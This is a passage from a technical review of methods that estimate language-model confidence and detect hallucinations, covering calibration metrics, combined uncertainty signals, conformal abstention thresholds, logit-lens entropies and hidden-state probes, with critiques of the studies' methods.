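Mbacke and colleagues describe a validation procedure for choosing between the two classifiers, but their figures suggest that they used the test answers to choose. For Llama 4 on SciQ, logistic regression averaged 0.817 over the five runs and the forest averaged 0.842, yet the reported result is 0.857. An average can exceed both only if the choice changed between runs and was usually the better classifier. The reported result is above both averages in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset and never below the higher one. Choosing whichever classifier scored higher on the test answers in each run always produces this pattern, whereas a choice made on separate answers would sometimes be wrong.

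The effect on the conclusions is small, partly because the "best semantic score" seems to have had the same advantage. Logistic regression alone still beats the best single signal in 13 of the 15 cases, and the random forest alone does so in 12. For the GPT-4.1 models, the average gain falls from 0.032 to 0.025 with logistic regression and to 0.029 with the random forest. The study also reports the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE within each family of methods, so the AUROC of 0.782 and the ECE of 0.040 on SimpleQA may come from different classifiers.

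### Whether more signals can harm calibration

Mbacke and colleagues argue that, under mild conditions, extra informative features "cannot worsen calibration" and can improve it. The Brier score is a good way to test this claim, because it measures calibration and the ability to tell answers apart at the same time. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, define it as the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome c (1 or 0):

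Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Now group the answers by confidence. Let group k have n_k answers with confidence p_k, of which a share o_k is correct. The outcomes in the group have a variance of o_k(1 − o_k), so their average squared distance from p_k is (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Averaged over the groups, the second part equals the variance of all the outcomes minus the variance between groups. With a for the overall accuracy, this gives

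Brier = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term measures miscalibration, much as ECE does, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The second term, resolution, measures how far the groups differ in accuracy. For a calibrated predictor, resolution equals the variance of the confidences, which is also called sharpness. The last term depends only on the language model's accuracy.

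Score B from the toy example in the first section, which gave half the answers 0.6 and the other half 0.4, has a miscalibration of 0, a resolution of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.24. A constant confidence of 0.5 on the same answers also has a miscalibration of 0, but it doesn't separate the answers more likely to be correct from the rest, so its resolution is 0 and its Brier score is 0.25.

An ideal predictor outputs the exact probability of a correct answer given its inputs, so it is calibrated whatever those inputs are. With no inputs, it would output the overall accuracy every time and have no calibration error. Extra signals therefore can't change its calibration, and can lower its Brier score only by increasing its resolution.

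Neither guarantee holds for a classifier fitted on limited data, because each added weight introduces estimation error. The study's results include counterexamples. P(True) with temperature scaling, which fits a single number, had a lower ECE than the full combination in 5 of the 12 GPT-4.1 cases, though never by more than 0.013. On SciQ, adding the neighbours to P(True) slightly lowered the AUROC for GPT-4.1. The clearest case is Llama 4 on SciQ, where both classifiers ranked answers worse on average than P(True) alone, although P(True) was apparently one of their inputs.

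### Whether APRICOT got a fair test

*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduced APRICOT, the closest earlier method. APRICOT trains DeBERTa, a small language model, to output a confidence from the question and answer. Like the Layer 6 study, it uses the answering model's record on similar questions, but as a training target instead of an input. Ulmer and colleagues embedded the training questions, clustered them by similarity, and trained DeBERTa to predict the answering model's accuracy in each question's cluster.

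For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, DeBERTa picked out individual errors better when trained on this target than on plain right-or-wrong labels, even though the target is the same for every answer in a cluster, right or wrong. Cluster targets gave an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.06, compared with 0.65 and 0.14 for plain labels. Some clusters contain only three questions, so an answer's own label can make up a third of its target, and averaging probably also removes noise. DeBERTa did fairly well even when it was given only the question, which suggests that it partly learns which kinds of question are hard.

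APRICOT's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 in the original tests but between 0.41 and 0.54 in the Layer 6 study, which is no better than guessing. Ulmer and colleagues had searched for a good learning rate for DeBERTa, while Mbacke and colleagues used the default settings. Mbacke and colleagues did tune their own method, searching over the penalty for the regression and the size and depth of the forest, yet they call the comparison fair on the grounds that their method needs no tuning.

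Default settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) also compared their own method with APRICOT on default settings, and APRICOT's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets. It fell to between 0.54 and 0.59 only when they trained APRICOT on one dataset and tested it on another. Xia and colleagues tested APRICOT on twelve language models, using datasets that included SciQ and Natural Questions, and found that its calibration error stayed fairly steady as accuracy varied.

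In the Layer 6 study, by contrast, APRICOT's ECE ranged from 0.011 to 0.966, although reporting 0.5 for every answer can never give an ECE above 0.5. The ECE of 0.966 was for GPT-4.1 on SciQ, where nearly all the answers must have been correct, so APRICOT gave them confidences close to 0. For GPT-4.1 nano on SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.943. Since even GPT-4o mini gets only 8% of these questions right, APRICOT must have given confidences close to 1 to answers that were nearly all wrong. Swapping the labels for right and wrong answers would produce errors in these directions, but the AUROCs near 0.5 mean that the network also learned almost nothing about individual answers. Whatever the cause, these results are not good evidence against APRICOT.

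### Whether the labels are always there

Mbacke and colleagues also argue that their method adds no new requirement, because nobody should deploy a language model without first testing it on labelled questions. This is often true, but a test set of a few hundred questions may be large enough to measure accuracy but too small for this method, which needs separate sets of answers for training, reference, temperature scaling and the final test. The reference set must also be large enough to contain close matches for future questions. Mbacke and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't test how performance changes with the set's size.

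Li and colleagues did run such a test for their own method, a neural network whose only input is how similar 30 sampled answers are to each other. Increasing the training set from 100 samples to 4,000 raised its AUROC from 0.812 to 0.860 and cut its ECE from 0.082 to 0.029. So 100 training samples were enough for most of the ranking ability, but good calibration required many more.

Calibration learned in this way also depends on where the labels come from. When Li and colleagues trained their network on TriviaQA and applied it to CoQA, its AUROC was 0.77, the same as after training on CoQA, but its ECE was 0.077 instead of 0.013. Using the neighbours might reduce this problem if the reference set covered the new questions, but a reference set from the old source would contain only distant matches.

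A modest number of new labels can repair much of the damage. Xiao and colleagues trained a language model to judge answers on one dataset, applied it to another, and recalibrated it with 5% of the new dataset, roughly 700 answers. Its ECE then matched that of a judge trained on the new dataset. The Layer 6 method would need more than recalibration after a change of language model, because its reference set records which questions the old model got right. The questions and reference answers could be reused, but the new model would have to answer every question and someone would have to grade its answers.

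## Word probabilities, disagreement in meaning, and the cost of false alarms: the BNY study

People usually use a confidence score to make a decision, such as which answers to send to a human reviewer. Flagging more answers catches more errors but also wastes more of the reviewers' time on correct answers. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, studied this trade-off at BNY, an American bank. They measured how many errors a method catches when its false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, is limited to 1–15%.

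Pawar and colleagues used only what a commercial interface returns, which is text and sometimes token probabilities. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets. Five are public: AA Omni Finance (questions on finance and law), AmbigQA (ambiguous questions with several valid answers), HotpotQA, SQuAD and a set of handwritten cheques from which the model reads the amount. They built the other two themselves. One contains invented financial texts to summarize, full of similar names and figures. The other, Long-Text QA, contains five-part questions about long documents that never include the answer to the fifth part. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1 (20 times for the cheques), and GPT-4.1 judged which answers were wrong.

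### TopK, Gated and Stacked

The study combines disagreement in meaning with token probabilities. To compute semantic entropy, it groups answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings rather than using a second model to check whether they imply each other. An answer joins an existing group if its similarity to the group's first member reaches a cut-off between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the dataset.

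TopK measures token uncertainty over all N answers:

TopK = (1/N) Σ Hᵢ + Var(ℓᵢ)

Hᵢ is the average token entropy of answer i, computed over the k most probable candidates at each position (normally five). ℓᵢ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and Var is the variance over the N answers. In the Gomez example, suppose the average entropy is 0.45, seven answers each have an average log-probability of −0.2, and the other three each have −0.8. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6² ≈ 0.08, so TopK is 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.53. The score needs no labelled answers, but nothing justifies giving the two terms equal weight. Pawar and colleagues also acknowledge that the variance produces extreme outliers.

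Gated uses semantic entropy (SE) when the answers form several groups and a trained classifier when they form only one. With K for the number of groups:

- K ≥ 2: score = SE
- K = 1: score = the probability of an error from a logistic regression on the token features

This puts an entropy and a probability on one scale, though the two aren't comparable. With plain semantic entropy, ten answers that split nine to one score 0.33. Ten matching answers would rank as riskier if the classifier gave them a 0.40 probability of being wrong. Converting both scores to calibrated probabilities first would solve this. The study's two versions of Gated use modified entropies, which have the same problem.

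Stacked uses both kinds of evidence for every question. It takes 33 measurements from each answer, including the lowest log-probability, the gap between the two most probable tokens, the largest jump in entropy and the answer's length. It then computes averages, variances and extremes of these measurements over the ten answers, and adds two to four semantic inputs. Each training set has at most 160 questions, so a regression on this many inputs would overfit. Stacked therefore standardises the inputs and uses principal component analysis to replace them with at most 15 weighted sums that preserve as much of their variation as possible. A logistic regression on these sums gives the probability of an error.

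Principal component analysis ignores the labels, so it can discard an input that varies little but predicts errors well. The many token features also easily outweigh the few semantic inputs. These problems may explain why Stacked did badly on AmbigQA with GPT-4.1-mini, where one version had an AUROC of 0.532 and plain semantic entropy had 0.631.

### When all the answers fall into one group

Semantic entropy is 0 when all of a model's answers to a question fall into one group. Among the questions that a model got wrong, the share where this happened ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on the financial summaries.

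TopK detects some of these errors. Among questions with a single group, the median TopK was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones on every dataset except SQuAD. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of wrong answers scored below the median correct answer. An uninformative signal would give 50%, so TopK ranges from fairly useful to useless on these questions.

The figure of 99% probably overstates how often the answers meant the same thing. Two summaries of one text have similar embeddings even if they give different revenue figures, and so do two cheque amounts that differ by a digit. The study also tested Von Neumann entropy, which doesn't require grouping the answers. The matrix of similarities between answers is scaled so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the entropy is −Σ λ ln λ, so even slight differences between answers affect the result. For GPT-5.4, switching to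 this measure raised the AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750 on the summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on the cheques, so the answers must have differed in informative ways that the grouping discarded. But for GPT-4.1-mini, Von Neumann entropy scored only 0.468 and 0.581 on the same datasets.

### The 26 comparisons

Four models and seven datasets make 28 combinations. The study has no cheque results for Llama, and all of Llama's labelled answers on Long-Text QA were wrong, which leaves 26. Stacked had or tied for the highest AUROC in 11. CoCoA, the product of token uncertainty and dissimilarity in meaning, led or tied in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and a semantic score in one. The best version of Stacked was within 0.05 of the highest AUROC in 20 combinations and within 0.02 in 16.

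These counts use the best of three versions of Stacked in each combination, but that choice makes little difference. On the 23 combinations without cheques, the version with only spectral inputs is within 0.05 of the leader in 16, compared with 17 for the best of the three. Stacked's advantage over methods without training labels is less certain. The CoCoA version that uses sequence probability is within 0.05 of the leader in 14 of the 23, and its average AUROC is 0.624, compared with 0.637 for the spectral version of Stacked. Without SQuAD, CoCoA is slightly ahead, with an average of 0.626 compared with 0.623 for Stacked.

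The next table gives AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini, followed by GPT-5.4, with one version of each method.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance | 0.508 / 0.507 | 0.747 / 0.721 | 0.687 / 0.580 | 0.619 / 0.611 | 0.763 / 0.713 |
| AmbigQA | 0.631 / 0.623 | 0.637 / 0.630 | 0.667 / 0.670 | 0.625 / 0.649 | 0.532 / 0.611 |
| HotpotQA | 0.504 / 0.624 | 0.664 / 0.709 | 0.681 / 0.681 | 0.677 / 0.691 | 0.621 / 0.710 |
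| SQuAD | 0.454 / 0.481 | 0.451 / 0.745 | 0.575 / 0.621 | 0.729 / 0.655 | 0.758 / 0.678 |
| Financial summaries | 0.504 / 0.492 | 0.611 / 0.560 | 0.513 / 0.694 | 0.575 / 0.409 | 0.571 / 0.516 |
| Long-Text QA | 0.475 / 0.620 | 0.681 / 0.685 | 0.683 / 0.725 | 0.731 / 0.435 | 0.683 / 0.725 |
| Cheques | 0.481 / 0.500 | 0.600 / 0.812 | 0.618 / 0.770 | 0.637 / 0.809 | 0.760 / 0.802 |

With GPT-5.4, methods that need no training labels led or tied on every dataset except HotpotQA, one of the seven, where another version of Stacked had the highest score, 0.720. The interface returned only one candidate for each GPT-5.4 token, so the entropy term in TopK was always 0 and only the variance term remained. Variance alone had the highest AUROC on AA Omni Finance, SQuAD and the cheques.

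Stacked also lost inputs, because it could not compute entropies or gaps without alternative tokens. When Pawar and colleagues kept one candidate instead of three for GPT-4.1-mini, the average AUROC of the Stacked versions fell from 0.741 to 0.634 on AA Omni Finance but barely changed on SQuAD. We therefore can't tell from the GPT-5.4 results whether training is less useful for a newer model or whether Stacked lacked information.

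All the rankings are uncertain, because no dataset has more than 200 labelled questions and Long-Text QA has only 30. For GPT-4.1-mini, the leading method's 95% confidence interval overlapped a competitor's on every dataset. On AA Omni Finance, for example, Stacked's interval ran from 0.67 to 0.82 and TopK's from 0.66 to 0.81. On Long-Text QA, Gated leads if one averages the AUROCs of the five test portions, but CoCoA leads if one pools the predictions before calculating AUROC.

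A second run of GPT-4.1-mini also suggests that the scores are uncertain. On AA Omni Finance, Stacked fell from 0.746 to 0.634 and TopK from 0.735 to 0.621. On the summaries, TopK fell from 0.610 to 0.309 and ranked wrong answers as safer than correct ones. These changes are larger than most differences between the leading methods in a single run.

Sampling settings can matter just as much. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered Stacked's average AUROC from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA but raised it from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA.

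### Answer length on SQuAD

For GPT-4.1-mini on SQuAD, Stacked scored about 0.76, while semantic entropy and TopK both scored about 0.45. The most informative feature was the answer's length. SQuAD's reference answers are short passages copied from a text, so a long answer often means that the model missed the right words. A confidence model that learns this rule would give low confidence to correct answers that need a full sentence. Pawar and colleagues warn that the pattern may reflect the format of the task, but they don't test Stacked with length removed.

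Length is a strong predictor in other studies too. *The Illusion of Progress* tested length alone on SQuAD with Llama 3.1 8B, using a language model to grade the answers. The length of one answer had an AUROC of 0.687, and the average length of ten answers had 0.716, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy.

Other signals can partly measure length too. In the same study, the correlation between perplexity and length was 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral, so a length correction fitted on one model could make the signal worse on the other. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in solutions to maths problems. The count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after the researchers removed the effect of length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths but 0.521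 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, and it transferred worse than any other signal they measured.

Length can be a sound signal as long as the questions are similar, because harder maths problems tend to need longer solutions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that uncertainty signals showed no consistent dependence on length, even though the share of hallucinated responses on one dataset rose from 0.27 among the shortest fifth to 0.85 among the longest.

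Researchers can check whether a confidence model relies on answer length by sorting answers into bins by length and matching correct and wrong answers within each bin. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for four models on SQuAD and HotpotQA, after which length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530. If a confidence model can still rank the matched answers, that ability must come from something other than length. In *U-Space* (2026), a similar control lowered the AUROC of length from 0.686 to 0.524, while the AUROC of the study's own uncertainty score fell by only 0.018.

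### What a score buys in practice

An AUROC doesn't directly tell a bank how many errors it will catch. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and an uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.78, close to the best in the BNY study. If the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, the separation between their averages is

D = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.78) = 1.09 standard deviations

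To flag only 5% of the correct answers, the cut-off has to be 1.64 standard deviations above their average. This is 0.55 above the average for wrong answers, and 29% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The score therefore catches 87 of the 300 errors and wrongly flags 35 of the 700 correct answers. The 878 unflagged answers include 665 correct ones, an accuracy of 76%. Other false-alarm rates give these results:

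| False-alarm rate | Correct answers flagged | Errors caught | Share of errors caught | Accuracy of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 33 | 11% | 72% |
| 5% | 35 | 87 | 29% | 76% |
| 15% | 105 | 157 | 52% | 81% |
| 30% | 210 | 214 | 71% | 85% |

Accuracy starts at 70%, so even accepting a 15% false-alarm rate improves it only moderately. To reach 90%, the bank would have to withhold about 630 of the 1,000 answers, including more than half of the correct ones. Raising the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81, a gain typical of the CVS Health ensembles, would increase the errors caught at the 5% false-alarm rate from 87 to 103.

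How useful a flag is also depends on how often the model is wrong. In the example, 71% of the answers flagged at the 5% rate are errors. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same cut-off would catch about 15 errors and flag 48 correct answers, so about three of every four flags would be false alarms.

Real scores can behave differently from normally distributed scores with the same AUROC. In the BNY study, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% caught many more errors on AA Omni Finance, SQuAD and the cheques, but few more on the financial summaries and Long-Text QA. The best method also changed with the false-alarm rate. On AmbigQA, it was TopK at 1% to 3% and CoCoA at higher rates.

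Small datasets make low false-alarm rates hard to measure. If 140 of 200 answers are correct, a 5% false-alarm rate means that seven correct answers are wrongly flagged. A cut-off chosen using those answers could easily have a true false-alarm rate between 2% and 9%.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A statistical guarantee can account for this sampling error by limiting how often the system will be wrong on new questions. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) adds such a guarantee to a trained confidence model in a system called UniCR. UniCR collects 8 to 32 signals, including token probabilities, agreement among samples, support from retrieved documents and the results of tools such as software tests. A logistic regression or small neural network combines them into a confidence c, and the system answers only if c is at least a threshold τ.

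UniCR can set τ in two ways. The simpler one uses a calibration set, a separate collection of labelled answers, and picks the threshold that lets the system answer the most questions while keeping the observed error rate within a target. This gives no guarantee, because the observed rate may be low by luck. The other way uses conformal risk control, a technique that sets thresholds from calibration data without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Oehri and colleagues give the formula

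τ = 1 − Quantile₁₋α {1 − cᵢ : answer i is wrong}

As printed, the formula works in the wrong direction. With α = 0.05, it puts τ at the 5th percentile of the wrong answers' confidences, so 95% of the wrong answers pass. Replacing 1 − α with α would let only 5% pass.

Even the corrected version limits the share of wrong answers that are shown, when it should limit the error rate among the answers shown. In the example of 1,000 answers, it would show 15 of the 300 wrong answers and 203 of the 700 correct ones, so 6.9% of the answers shown would be wrong. The paper also defines a loss as the share of all questions for which a wrong answer is shown. Keeping that share at 5% while answering half the questions would allow an error rate of 10% among the answers shown. Oehri and colleagues report error rates of 4.8% to 5.3% for a target of 5%, but the printed formula would rarely produce such results,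 so the reported rates need independent confirmation.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains why the error rate among accepted answers is harder to control. Standard conformal risk control requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, but here accepting another wrong answer raises the loss and accepting another correct one lowers it.

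Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, control this error rate directly. For each possible threshold, they count the calibration answers that the system would accept, m, and the wrong ones among them, w. They then compute an upper limit on the true error rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound:

R_upper = BetaInv(1 − δ; w + 1, m − w)

BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative distribution function. The bound is the highest true error rate at which the probability of w or fewer errors among m answers is at least δ. With δ = 0.05, 5 errors in 100 accepted answers give a bound of 10.2%, which is too high to promise an error rate of at most 5%. That promise requires at least 59 accepted answers, even if none is wrong. If the 1,000 answers in the example were a calibration set, the 24% error rate among the unflagged answers would have a bound of about 27%, so the promised accuracy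 could be about 73%.

COIN starts at the strictest threshold, moves towards looser ones, and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds the target α. The true error rate among accepted answers is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. A search that started at a threshold accepting a single answer would stop immediately, because the bound there is at least 0.95. The user therefore has to fix in advance a starting threshold that accepts enough answers.

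The guarantee limits errors but not refusals. With a poor signal, a system may have to refuse nearly every question to meet the target, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) notes that a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones allows fewer refusals at the same risk. With Qwen2.5 14B on multiple-choice commonsense questions, Wang and colleagues kept 85% of the correct answers at a target error rate of 15% and all of them at 19%.

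The guarantee assumes that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning roughly that both come from the same source in no particular order. A threshold calibrated on trivia therefore has no guarantee on questions about bank regulations, and a new version of the language model requires new calibration answers. Oehri and colleagues claim that UniCR remains valid when the questions change, but they acknowledge elsewhere that a large change may violate exchangeability.

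The guarantee also covers only errors that the labels capture. On open questions, Wang and colleagues by default counted an answer as correct if its embedding similarity to the reference answer was above 0.7. An answer worded like the reference but with the wrong year could easily pass, so the rate of factual errors might be above 5% even when the guaranteed 5% rate holds under these labels.

Finally, the limit applies to the average over all accepted answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can have low uncertainty and so be accepted. A system could meet a 5% target overall and still be wrong on most questions about one obscure subject.

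## Signals from inside the model, and classifiers that read hidden states directly

Nearly all the confidence models described so far use a language model's text and token probabilities, which appear only at the end of its computation. Anyone who has the model's weights can also read the intermediate values it computes. Some researchers reduce these values to a short list of handcrafted features, while others train a probe on the hidden states to learn which patterns in them predict whether an answer is correct.

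### The logit lens

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network made of a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of a few thousand numbers called the residual stream, or running state. Each layer adds to this state twice. Its attention part adds information from earlier tokens, such as "Gomez" and "cartoons" in the question. Its feed-forward part works on one position at a time and adds information that training has stored in its weights, such as which actor played which character. With xₗ for the running state after layer l, aₗ for the attention output and mₗ for the feed-forward output:

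xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

After the last layer, the network rescales the running state, multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to the numbers z from any earlier point:

lens(z) = softmax(W × norm(z))

The result is a rough estimate of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. In the Gomez example, the lens might give four names a probability of 0.25 each after layer 10, for an entropy of 1.39. After the last layer, it gives the model's real token probabilities, so the entropy is the ordinary token entropy, which is 0.80 for the first name.

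*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the lens to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the running state at every layer, and keeps only the entropy of each result. This gives three numbers per layer, for a total of 84 for Qwen2.5 7B, 96 for Llama 3 8B and 126 for Gemma 2 9B. Because the attention and feed-forward outputs are only additions to the running state, their lens results show how sharply each output favours some tokens over others, rather than predicting the next token.

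Entropy doesn't record which tokens are likely. If the attention output gives "John" a probability of 0.9 and the feed-forward output gives "Ted" 0.9, with one alternative each, both entropies are 0.33, just as they would be if both outputs gave "John" 0.9. Yang and colleagues added a measure of this disagreement at each layer, but it raised the AUROC by only 0.001 on average. The entropy of the running state probably already reflects most such conflicts, because adding two outputs that favour different names spreads the probability over both.

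### What TriLens found

A small neural network, with about 23,000 weights for Llama, turns the entropies into a score. Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on 10,000 examples from each of four datasets, half correct and half wrong, using 80% for training. The datasets are HaluEval, which contains correct and hallucinated answers; SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD; HotpotQA; and TriviaQA. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three language models and includes four of the six baselines. SAPLMA is a classifier that reads hidden states directly, while the ICR Probe uses one handcrafted number per layer to describe how the running state changes.

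| Dataset | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | SAPLMA | ICR Probe | TriLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.564 | 0.707 | 0.772 | 0.806 | 0.916 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.570 | 0.654 | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.917 |
| HotpotQA | 0.666 | 0.697 | 0.793 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.772 | 0.869 |

TriLens had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA scored 0.830 and TriLens 0.810.

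The gain again comes from combining many weak signals. For Qwen on HaluEval, the running-state entropy from the best single layer had an AUROC of only 0.633. Combining the running-state entropies from all 28 layers raised this to 0.848, and adding the attention and feed-forward entropies raised it to 0.905. Across all 12 combinations, the running-state entropies alone averaged 0.868, and all three kinds of entropy together averaged 0.909. When Yang and colleagues added a similar measure, how far each layer's lens result is from the final one, the average AUROC for Llama changed by less than 0.001, although that measure alone scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

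The short summary of entropies beats SAPLMA, a classifier that reads the hidden states directly. This suggests that the summary works well with limited labels. It doesn't mean that the hidden states contain less information, because the entropies come from the same activity, and a perfect classifier with access to all of it and unlimited labels would do at least as well. But SAPLMA reads only selected layers, and 8,000 training examples are not many for inputs with thousands of numbers.

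The answers in this test may also differ from those a confidence model would see in use. Yang and colleagues feed each question and answer through the network as finished text. For HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 they use the labels supplied with the dataset, so the wrong answers apparently come from the dataset and not from the model. A model's own errors are likely to be harder to detect, because they usually consist of tokens to which it assigned a high probability, whereas it may assign a low probability to a wrong answer it didn't generate.

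The entropy baseline looks too weak as well. For Llama on TriviaQA, the running-state entropy after the last layer, which is the same as token entropy, had an AUROC of 0.834 alone. On the same data, the length-normalised entropy baseline scored 0.593, and both SAPLMA and the ICR Probe scored below 0.76. The last-layer and baseline entropies probably cover different tokens or average them differently, but the paper describes its own rule for choosing tokens only as "fixed". On this dataset, the other 95 entropies raised the AUROC by 0.05 over what token probabilities could provide.

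The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. TriLens averages 0.909 in the main results but 0.869 in one of the paper's control experiments, which supposedly follows the same procedure. A plain logistic regression on the same entropies averages 0.878. All three averages are still well above the ICR Probe's 0.788.

### Probes that read hidden states

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. For each token i, the probe takes the hidden state hᵢ from a layer near the end of the network and computes

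pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · hᵢ + b)))

The classifier is a logistic regression with one weight for each number in the hidden state, or 4,096 weights for Llama 3.1 8B. A wrong date may contain only one wrong token, so training gradually shifts from scoring every token to scoring only the token with the highest pᵢ in each name or date. That pᵢ is also the final score for the name or date.

Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels by searching the web for every name, date or citation in an answer. In the table, the first figure for each model is the highest AUROC achieved by perplexity, token entropy or semantic entropy. Training the LoRA probe also adjusts the language model, through small added matrices.

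| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B: best signal | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Llama 3.3 70B: best signal | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (reasoning) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

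On long answers, the linear probe's AUROC is 0.09 to 0.23 higher than that of the best uncertainty signal. At a 10% false-alarm rate on LongFact, the probe caught 65% of the wrong items for the 70B model, while the best signal caught 39%. On short trivia answers from the smaller model, however, plain token entropy beat the probe by 0.02. Entropy's AUROC of 0.938 there is far above the 0.593 it scored in the TriLens experiments, which used the same dataset and a closely related model. Obeso and colleagues scored each answer by its single highest token value, so that confident tokens don't mask one doubtful name.

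Long text gives a model more ways to phrase each sentence, which raises entropy at tokens that have nothing to do with the facts. A probe can learn to ignore this uncertainty. But the baselines are single signals with no training, so the table doesn't show how a trained combination would do. If the signals were independent given correctness, the two-signal formula would give the 8B model an AUROC of about 0.82 on LongFact from perplexity and semantic entropy, and about 0.72 on HealthBench from token entropy and semantic entropy. Both are below the linear probe's AUROC, and real signals overlap, so combining the usual signals probably wouldn't close the gap on long answers.

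Some of the probe's advantage may come from Claude's labels. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. When Claude reported that it lacked the information to decide, Obeso and colleagues counted the item as hallucinated. A probe that learns to flag obscure names would therefore match these labels well even when the names are real, while an untrained signal can't learn Claude's labeling habits. The labels can't explain the whole advantage, since the probes also did well on MATH, where correctness doesn't depend on what a web search finds.

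The LoRA probe can damage the model it monitors. Without a safeguard, the 8B model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36% of the time. Penalising changes to the output probabilities during training prevented the damage and left the AUROC on LongFact at 0.890. A linear probe avoids the problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

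### Probes for single claims

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) score whole claims instead of tokens. GPT-4o-mini splits a long answer into short statements that each make sense alone, such as "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences." A language model then processes each statement, and logistic regression or boosted trees convert the hidden state at the statement's last token into a confidence score. For Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token gave an AUROC of 0.80 on validation data, compared with 0.55 for the first token. Boosted trees were only slightly better than logistic regression.

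The probes were trained on claims about varied topics from LongFact and tested on biographies. Their AUROCs rose from 0.726 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.758 for one with 405 billion. The larger model's probe also had nearly three times as many training claims, so it isn't clear how much of the small rise comes from model size.

On the same models and biographies, the probes beat semantic entropy, P(True) and SelfCheckGPT, in which the model here checks each claim against its earlier text. They roughly matched methods that compare the claims in several sampled answers, while using up to 100 times less computation. Han and colleagues show these comparisons only in a chart, without exact margins, and they ran semantic entropy on only a fifth of the claims because it takes so much computation. The task is also harder for semantic entropy, because a second model must first turn each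 claim into questions that the claim would answer.

Han and colleagues call their probes well calibrated because accuracy rises as they discard the least confident claims. But any score that ranks claims well would pass this test, including score A from the first section, whose confidences were far too high.

The probes also combine weak signals. For the 3B model, Han and colleagues pick out five neurons (single numbers within the hidden states) and give their average values for true and false claims. Neuron 103 in layer 9, for example, averages 0.329 for true claims and 0.205 for false ones, with standard deviations of about 0.2. If its values are normally distributed, its AUROC is 0.67. The other four have AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.65, and all five together would reach about 0.79 if they were independent given correctness. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a confidence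 model with handcrafted features does, but its inputs are thousands of hidden-state values instead of features chosen by hand.

### Transfer between question sets

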